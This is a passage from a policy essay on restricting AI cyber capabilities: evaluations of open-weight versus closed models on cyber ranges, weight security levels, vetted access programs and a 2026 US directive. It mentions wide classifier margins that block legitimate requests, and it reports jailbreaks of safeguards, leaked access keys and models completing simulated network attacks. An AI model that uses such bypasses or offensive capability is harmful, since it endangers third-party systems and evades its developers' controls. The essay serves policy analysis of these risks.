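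If a test is classified, the public has to trust the agency that runs it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI on faith in institutions instead of verifiable evidence. AISI has shown that partial disclosure is possible. It describes its simulated networks and reports which models beat them, so outsiders can at least see what the institute measured and argue about whether it matters. The NSA could publish a similar description of its threshold without releasing the tasks. A developer could then cite that description if it thought its model had been placed on the wrong side of the threshold, as could a member of Congress who thought the threshold was too high.

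A capability test can miss dangers it wasn't designed to measure. The order's tests measure cyber skills, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology could fall below the threshold. The phrase "national security risks" in the reported definition might cover such a model, but officials would still need a way to test its virology skills.

A government could use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which to restrict. The AI Act already works partly like this, since its compute threshold creates a presumption that the developer can dispute, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. But this approach would miss a dangerous model trained with little compute, as the 40-billion-parameter one might be. The government could therefore also test any model that scored close to an already restricted one on ordinary public benchmarks,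 especially if its developer planned to publish the weights.

The Diffusion Rule did have a way for a restriction to end, which a capability test lacks. A fixed threshold would keep a closed model restricted even after people could download an equally dangerous one. If the dangerous skill is building exploits, the restriction would then mostly keep a useful tool from defenders, and the developer could still run safeguards if it sold the model to the public. So a government might sensibly restrict a model because of a test result and lift the restriction when a comparable open-weight model appears. It should check that the two models are comparable on the dangerous skill, because similar training compute, the Diffusion Rule's measure, would not establish that.

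## How fast a capability passes from restricted to widely available

A restriction that ends once a comparable open-weight model appears could last for years or for a few months, depending on how quickly other developers catch up and whether one of them publishes its weights.

### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use a simple model of training costs. A developer spends i dollars on training compute. The function f_h gives the number of operations this money buys, and f_a gives the performance a model reaches with that many operations. Performance is therefore

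p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Over time, chips get cheaper and algorithms get more efficient, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys a better model each year.

According to their figures, the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Together, these rates would cut training costs by a factor of roughly 2^(1/2) × 2^(12/9), or about 3.6, each year. This is close to the rate in one of their examples, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold fall each year.

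Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that cost $100 million to train. At that rate, a company with $10 million could match the model in a little under two years, and a group with $1 million could match it in a little over three and a half. But after two years, the first developer could use $100 million to train a much better model, one that would have cost $1.3 billion at the start.

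Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will usually be the first to reach a new capability, including a dangerous one. They won't always notice it, because a capability can appear abruptly even when performance improves smoothly. A developer that tests carelessly may learn about it only after releasing the model.

The leaders' advantage has been larger than in the basic model because they keep raising their budgets. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, over 20 times as much as GPT-3. Leading developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training data in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

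Developers with the most compute usually reach a capability first and stay ahead, but there are two important exceptions. The first is tasks with a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute gives the leader almost no advantage and everyone else catches up. The second is specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, so a dangerous biological tool might first appear outside the large AI companies.

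### What Pilz and colleagues infer for policy

They recommend overseeing the largest compute investors and think this can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Governments could require these developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and share the results. Society should prepare during the critical period, their term for the time between a developer's discovery of a capability and its spread to malicious users. Toner's later adaptation buffer is a similar idea.

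Large developers could also use their better models to build defences against weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would always work, because even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one. When a capability strongly favours attackers, they want governments to prepare ways to restrict it before it spreads, since a pause in development works best while few developers can continue. They also advise against publishing the weights of advanced models, and would share them only with responsible researchers.

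Their model supports both restriction and preparation. It is little help in estimating how long the critical period lasts, because the curves are only conceptual and the cost figures are mostly from image recognition.

If training costs fall 3.6-fold a year, matching a $100 million model still costs about $59 million five months after it appears. A developer that catches up this quickly must be rich or have found a shortcut. If that developer publishes its model's weights, a group with only $1 million can have the capability after five months, rather than waiting more than three and a half years until it can afford to train such a model itself.

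Someone who has the weights still needs hardware to run them, but this obstacle shrinks too. According to August 2025 research in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

### The falling cost of use

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $7.70 after one year and 59 cents after two.

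This estimate covers the cost of using a model, which determines how often someone with access can apply a given skill. It doesn't cover the cost of training, which determines who can build a model with that skill.

A lower price per attempt can greatly improve an attacker's chance of success. Someone with $1,000 could make 10 attempts at $100 each, or 130 a year later. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would rise from about 10% to 73%, with no improvement in the underlying skill. Real attacks have other costs, which may fall more slowly. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 preparing theirs.

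Open-weight models are often cheaper to use than closed ones. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost AISI $12.50 a task, while V4-Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months later, cost 28 cents, based on the developers' advertised prices. A capability that spreads to open-weight models may therefore reach many people who could not afford the closed model, as well as those its safeguards would have stopped.

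### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers measure the lag by giving an open-weight model and a series of closed models the same tests. They find the closed model that scored about the same as the open one and count the months between the two release dates.

AISI used two kinds of test in July 2026. One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and exploiting websites, ranging in difficulty from tasks for technically minded novices to tasks for experts with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The open-weight GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro lagged by five months.

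The other kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. The estimated lag is therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten in AISI's internal tests through most of 2025.

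AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them than short tasks. It also didn't try very hard to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than estimated. AISI warned that the estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models for the US government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6 on cyber skill, again a lag of four months. CAISI combined results from several benchmarks using a statistical method that accounts for each task's difficulty.

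Epoch AI also combines benchmarks into an index. Its cyber estimate of six to seven months is for GLM-5.3, a later model than those AISI tested in July. For general ability, Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than its October 2025 figure of three months.

| Tester and date | Skill | Open-weight models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | Several | 6–10 |
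| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of the best | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The estimated lags are all months rather than years. They show no clear trend, because AISI's estimate of the cyber lag shrank while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly, and the two used different tasks and models. A planner who needs a single estimate for cyber could reasonably use four to seven months, and should prepare for four.

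### One success or a reliable skill

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI and CAISI tested the model in July, about a week after its release and shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. To compare it with American models, they switched off those models' system-level safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attacks in the tests.

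The first test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far it gets toward a full exploit. The lowest steps include reproducing a crash, and the highest is running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never reached the highest step, while the best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

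Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

No model had finished the attack before April. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Mythos Preview succeeded in three out of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 in two out of ten a few weeks later. The first open-weight model finished the attack about three months after the first closed one. In July, open models were still less reliable than the best closed ones, so the lag in reliability was longer than three months.

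The better definition depends on the attacker. A criminal who can try hundreds of weakly defended companies needs only an occasional success, but a spy trying to break into one particular company needs a reliable model, because the first attempt may be noticed.

### The same lag at a higher level

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new cyber ranges, all harder than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results in detail.

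The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows baseline security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, the model starts outside with no password and has to break in through a vulnerable website. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed this version once in ten attempts, and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be chance, so the models appear about equally good.

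A successful Kimi run cost around $42. If failed runs on the first range cost about the same, an attacker would spend roughly $140 per break-in. The model didn't refuse any requests, so AISI didn't have to remove any safeguards.

The lag was about four and a half months between the two releases, or about five until the weights were public, well within AISI's July range. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while openly available models had become more skilled. In June, the best open-weight model typically stalled a third of the way through an attack on a weakly defended network. By November, anyone could download one that sometimes defeated a network with standard protections.

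Results on the third range, Zero Energy, show how far the closed models had advanced in the meantime. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and did not plant a route for an attacker to find. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 each failed all 12 attempts. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours at a cost of $168. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

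AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The lack of defenders may be the larger problem. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, barely better than its predecessor, and it failed against fully hardened targets. A company with a competent security team is probably safer than Zero Energy was.

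Still, the comparison explains why a steady lag is not very reassuring. If open models are always L months behind, then

open level today = closed level L months ago.

When closed models improve quickly, open models improve just as quickly after a lag of L months. Adding four to seven months to GPT-6 Astra's release date suggests that an open-weight model able to defeat Zero Energy will arrive between January and April 2027. This estimate extrapolates from only a few cases, but it is consistent with AISI's expectation that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models during 2027.

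Defenders get about as much notice as before but have to prepare for a stronger attack. In the exposure calculation, L stays the same while H, the time to harden, may grow. A company can install antivirus software and disable weak login methods much faster than it can secure a network against an attacker who can find routes its designers didn't know about.

Better models also make the lag harder to measure. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. No later closed model can score higher, so open models will appear to catch up on that test even if closed models keep getting better at building exploits. Some real tasks may have a ceiling too. Once a model can break into every hospital that runs outdated software, a better model puts those hospitals in little additional danger.

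### Improvements after release

People rarely use a model alone. They put it inside software that gives it tools, stores its notes, splits up the work, checks the results and prompts it to try again. Improving this software can make an old model more capable without any change to its weights. Comparisons of models at release don't account for these later gains.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 contain a small example. The model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics benchmarks without a short prompt from Z.ai on how to lay out its answers. CAISI also tends to get lower scores than other testers on a well-known programming benchmark, probably because it uses different prompts and software and sets a different limit on how much text models can produce. None of these differences is in the weights. The Firefox attacks are a more serious example, since Ament and colleagues spent much of their money finding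 a setup in which GLM-5.3 could succeed.

The result of a test at release is therefore a lower limit on what people may eventually do with a model. Every existing copy of an open-weight model gains the ability as soon as its owner installs the new software, so the sudden jump that Toner worries about could happen without anyone releasing a new model. A cautious government would repeat its tests on old open-weight models as the software improves, if only to know what attackers can now do.

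Good software helps closed models as well, so it needn't shorten the measured lag. But the level that is freely available rises either way.

Further training can do more than software, though it needs far more money and expertise. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model learns from its main body of text. The company had it practise tasks from hundreds of fields by trial and error. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came about three months later, matched Mythos 5 on harder networks. Kimi K3's weights were due to be public by the end of July, so another rich developer could in principle have done the same with them.

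Moonshot AI did show some restraint. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. This evidently didn't stop the model from attacking AISI's networks. It may have done more to limit exploit development, where Kimi K3 was weakest, but AISI didn't test that skill in December.

### How much of the lag depends on distillation

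Catching up in five months seems to require a shortcut. One possibility is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Kapoor doubts that American companies could lengthen the lag much by preventing distillation.

The tests of Kimi K3 offer some evidence for the other side. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with attacks. Anyone who collects Claude's answers to train another model would therefore get many examples of good programming but few of good exploits. The resulting model would do well on ordinary benchmarks and badly at building exploits, as Kimi K3 did. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards turned off, so they measured skills that someone training on the models' public answers could hardly reach.

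The pattern continued with the next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 55 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But Kimi K3.1 Pro never solved Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra solved in every completed run.

If The Decoder's explanation is right, the difference between Epoch AI's two lags is a very crude estimate of how much time distillation saves open models. They were four months behind on general ability, which others can distil, and six to seven months behind on cyber skill, much of which they can't, so the difference is two to three months. Closing the leading models completely might delay open models by more than this, because general skill learned by distillation also helps with hacking.

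But CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was about six months behind in general and only four months behind on cyber. A simpler explanation for good scores on general benchmarks is that developers train with popular benchmarks in mind. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as better at coding than Anthropic's Opus 4.7, but on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

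The developers' own training also explains some of how their models caught up. Moonshot AI attributes Kimi K3.1 Pro's gains to its post-training, and Z.ai says much the same about GLM-5.3, which it trained directly on security tasks. If blocked answers had left a gap in these models' cyber skills, a few months of training seem to have closed much of it. This supports Kapoor's view, although neither company has shown that it trained its model without answers from American models.

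Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public, but OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good, within weeks. An open-weight model finished The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview. The episode shows that one company can't hold a capability back by itself for long. Because GPT-5.5 was public, we can't tell what would have happened if every American developer had kept its best model private.

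Even then, some knowledge would get out. Pilz and colleagues mention employees who change jobs, theft of weights, and researchers who discover the same method independently. So nobody can say with much confidence whether closing American models would add one month to the lag or six. Six extra months would end the four-month exposure in the earlier illustration, while one would only shorten it.

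## Who is kept out of restricted models and who is let in

The lag helps defenders only if attackers can't get at the closed model in the meantime. The developer guards the weights against theft, decides who may use the model through its service, and sets safeguards that limit what those people can do with it.

Some failures of these protections are easier to reverse than others. The developer can't undo the theft of a model's weights. If the wrong person gets an account, the developer can close it, although it may not notice for weeks. If somebody finds a way around the safeguards, the developer can usually repair them, but other people may have used the same trick by then.

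### Guarding the weights

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The report sorts attackers into five groups by their resources and defines a security level (SL) for each. A developer at a given level can probably stop the corresponding group and all weaker ones.

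| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
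| SL4 | Leading state-backed hackers, in operations they can run over 100 times a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because the weights of a frontier model are so large. If they fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte a second. If the hardware allows only a megabyte a second, copying takes about 23 days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing. Some of the experts thought the limit would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it would severely harm that work without stopping thieves.

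They disagreed even more about what it takes to stop a state. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to set out detailed requirements for AI datacentres at that level.

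How much security a developer needs depends on what the restriction is for. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep weights from terrorists and ideological insiders, which takes roughly SL3. Keeping them from China would take SL4 or SL5. But states sometimes lose secrets. The WannaCry ransomware, which according to RAND infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, used an exploit that had leaked from the NSA. If a spy agency stole a model and then was as careless with it, criminals could get the weights without breaking into the developer's network.

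Developers have published little about which security level they meet. In *Security*, a talk on protecting datacentres and weights, Lisa Thiergart said that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but she stressed that this was her own estimate.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a security standard called ASL-3, which includes protecting model weights from attackers who don't work for a state. The company's aim was much the same in August 2026, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The standard covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use previously unknown attacks. Anthropic said no frontier developer, itself included, could stop these. The standard is therefore slightly weaker than RAND's SL3,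 which also covers insiders.

Anthropic lists ten protections for its weights, such as a limit on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. It has blacked out caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the protections work in practice.

Anthropic expects protecting model weights from theft to get harder, because it keeps adding datacentres from suppliers whose security varies and because better AI helps thieves. Stricter customer checks also give criminals who can no longer open an account more reason to steal the weights.

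Anthropic's stated security goals go well beyond what it has achieved. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls for quick and dramatic improvement in preventing theft. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 scaling policy recommends that the industry protect weights even from a company's own chief executive, and it names the SL4 security level. Anthropic also plans "moonshot" research into stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, to be ready by the time AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's security is still "stuck at ASL-3".

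Even if the weights are perfectly protected, the knowledge of how to train a model can still get out. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that an employee can give away some of that knowledge in a short conversation.

### One model under two names

Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only vetted users can use it. The first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out on June 9, 2026. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. The public can therefore use the model for programming or research without access to its full ability to attack computers.

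Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company tries to separate the skills of attackers from those of defenders, which is difficult because both need to find flaws. Anthropic trains the model to refuse harmful requests and also uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look harmful. The classifiers block clearly harmful and ambiguous requests, plus a range of requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this last group a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

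The margin catches harmful requests that look almost innocent. Because of the margin, a user who gets slightly past the classifiers usually gets help only with something harmless, but legitimate users get more refusals.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 100,000 requests about security are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifiers block 90 of these and 1,000 legitimate requests. With a wide margin, they block 99 harmful requests and 10,000 legitimate ones. The wider margin therefore blocks nine more harmful requests and 9,000 more legitimate ones. Vetting can greatly reduce the number of legitimate requests blocked. If most of the people making them can prove who they are, the developer can relax the classifiers for those people and keep the wide margin for everyone else.

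Anthropic also keeps Fable and Mythos users' data for 30 days by default so that it can look for patterns across many requests. This partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's point that each step of an attack can look harmless on its own. It also helps when a criminal steals a customer's account. Anthropic reported catching several attacks on customers this way, according to the commentary on its risk report. But some businesses refuse to let a supplier keep their data, and an attacker can still spread the steps over several accounts or companies.

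The line between the public and restricted models depends heavily on these safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for the November 2026 version, gives results from a cyber test called CyScenarioBench. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, and its restricted predecessor, Mythos 5.1, scored 61.7%. Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that anyone can use, scored 67.6% with its safeguards switched off. On this test, the public model had more cyber skill than a recent restricted one, and only its safeguards kept the public from using that skill.

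### How the companies choose users

Anthropic chose who got access to Mythos Preview when it began releasing the model in April. Organisations spent the next two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and in early June Anthropic expanded the group to more than 200 companies and governments. Many of them sell security products, so access could give them an advantage over competitors. Axios also notes that selective access lets AI companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

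By October, applicants could follow published rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Building exploits and testing systems with their owners' permission | Testing power grids, flight systems and other critical systems |
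| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation has to give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it also has to show that it does red-team work, for instance with its testers' professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. It must run background checks and control the devices its staff use. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access.

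Approved users still face limits. Anthropic forbids extortion, the mass destruction of data and several other activities in all three tiers, and it can withdraw access at any time. Security companies need separate permission to use the model for their customers.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. By April the company was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access. The company illustrates them with a published software flaw:

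- The public version of GPT-5.5 refuses to write a demonstration of how to exploit the flaw, but offers help with checking for it and fixing it.
- A vetted defender who asks GPT-5.5 for the same demonstration gets one, to test a repair on their own system.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber will also try the exploit on a live system, for professional testers who have the owner's permission. OpenAI gives it to fewer people and checks them more thoroughly.

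OpenAI requires stronger protection for these accounts because anyone who stole one would get the owner's privileges. It still blocks requests to steal credentials or attack other people's systems. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and doesn't intend it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. Both companies therefore give vetted users and the public models of about the same ability, with different safeguards.

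Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) also reports that the company's most permissive model went first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Any programme that checks users one by one favours those it checks first. Published criteria are still better than lobbying, because they give outsiders a basis on which to apply.

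Anthropic also helps defenders without letting them use Mythos directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background. A customer submits its code and receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot ask for an exploit. This reduces the risk without removing it. A criminal could still submit someone else's open-source code and learn where it is weak, though that is less useful than a finished attack.

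### When access and safeguards fail

In April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use the model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took any weights. The incident shows that misused access is much easier to recover from than stolen weights, but also that people who aren't on a short list of approved users can still gain access.

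The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a longer failure. For 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic mistakenly left its biological classifiers off on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had this access, and the outside vendors who vetted them often used weak checks. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

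Other developers' safeguards are weaker. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. Safeguards still make a difference. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested models on cyberattacks, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers couldn't finish, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks.

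In September, Anthropic (2026) published cases of criminals using its models between December 2025 and August 2026. All the criminals had used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging, but Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and Fable and Mythos were new. The cases also show that criminals can do harm without the most capable models.

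### The directive of June 2026

On June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

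Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes running a script to see when Fable 5 would stop answering. The model stopped at 9:59 p.m., about four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

The government cited national security. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government had learned of their report, though the letter to Anthropic gave no details.

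In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. In Anthropic's later, more thorough tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. The company argued that if a rule required developers to recall a model for a fault like this, nobody could release a new one.

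Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its product back. But it named the models it had compared, and several belonged to competitors, so a false claim would have been risky. The comparison is also the right one, because a jailbreak is dangerous if it gives an attacker something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, and this one apparently didn't.

The government's caution was still understandable. On June 12 it knew that someone had got past the safeguards of a very capable new model, and it couldn't rule out that the same approach would unlock something worse. The US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing those safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic thought somebody would probably find one eventually.

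Even so, the order was a poor fit for the problem. The fault was in Fable 5's safeguards, but the government restricted access by nationality, which is a very weak indicator of whether someone is a criminal. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American hacker could have kept using the model while a British hospital could not. The order also covered Mythos 5, although its users were vetted defenders who already had fewer safeguards and didn't need a jailbreak. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and tech industries.

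On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group, which Bove puts at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Partners in other countries had to wait. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

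By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. According to the company, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. After the models returned, the new classifier also blocked more ordinary programming requests from honest users.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it also began drafting a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The draft asks four questions:

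- How much does the jailbreak add to what people can already do with other tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does an attacker need to use it?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

The June jailbreak would score very low on the first question. Agreement on the answers might have led to a repair instead of a shutdown. But Anthropic and the other three companies all make money from Claude, which the three offer through their cloud services, so a government would have good reason to do its own scoring.

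Anthropic wants Congress to pass a law giving the government the power to stop a release, with a transparent process based on technical facts. The executive order of June 2 had made review voluntary, and the government used its export control powers instead. Defenders who rely on a restricted model therefore have to worry about losing it overnight, and a hospital or bank might reasonably hesitate to build its security around one.

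### Whether better models let defenders stay ahead

If access controls and safeguards mostly work, vetted defenders have a better model than most attackers. If that advantage were enough to keep defenders ahead, a government could restrict only the newest models and let older ones spread.

Toner thinks it is enough only in some cases. A simple model, which is an illustration and not a published result, helps to identify the cases. Suppose a program has n flaws. An attacker's older model finds each flaw with probability a. The defenders' newer model finds each with probability d, and if it does, a repair reaches users in time with probability r. If all of these are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one unrepaired flaw is

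1 − (1 − a(1 − dr))^n.

Suppose a program has 20 flaws and an attacker finds each with probability 0.5. If the defenders find 95% of the flaws and every repair arrives in time, the attacker's chance of success is about 40%. If only 60% of the repairs arrive in time, the attacker's chance rises to over 99%. At that repair rate, giving the defenders a model that finds every flaw barely helps, because the attacker's chance is still about 99%.

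Assuming independence is too pessimistic about the defenders' model. A new model will probably find the flaws that an old model can find, so d may be close to 1 for the flaws that matter. But then the outcome depends almost entirely on r, and a better model alone does little to speed up repairs.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* identifies the bottleneck as checking, reporting and patching flaws, not finding them. According to CyberScoop, a joint report by three security organisations concluded that attackers with AI were likely to overwhelm organisations in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than anyone could patch them.

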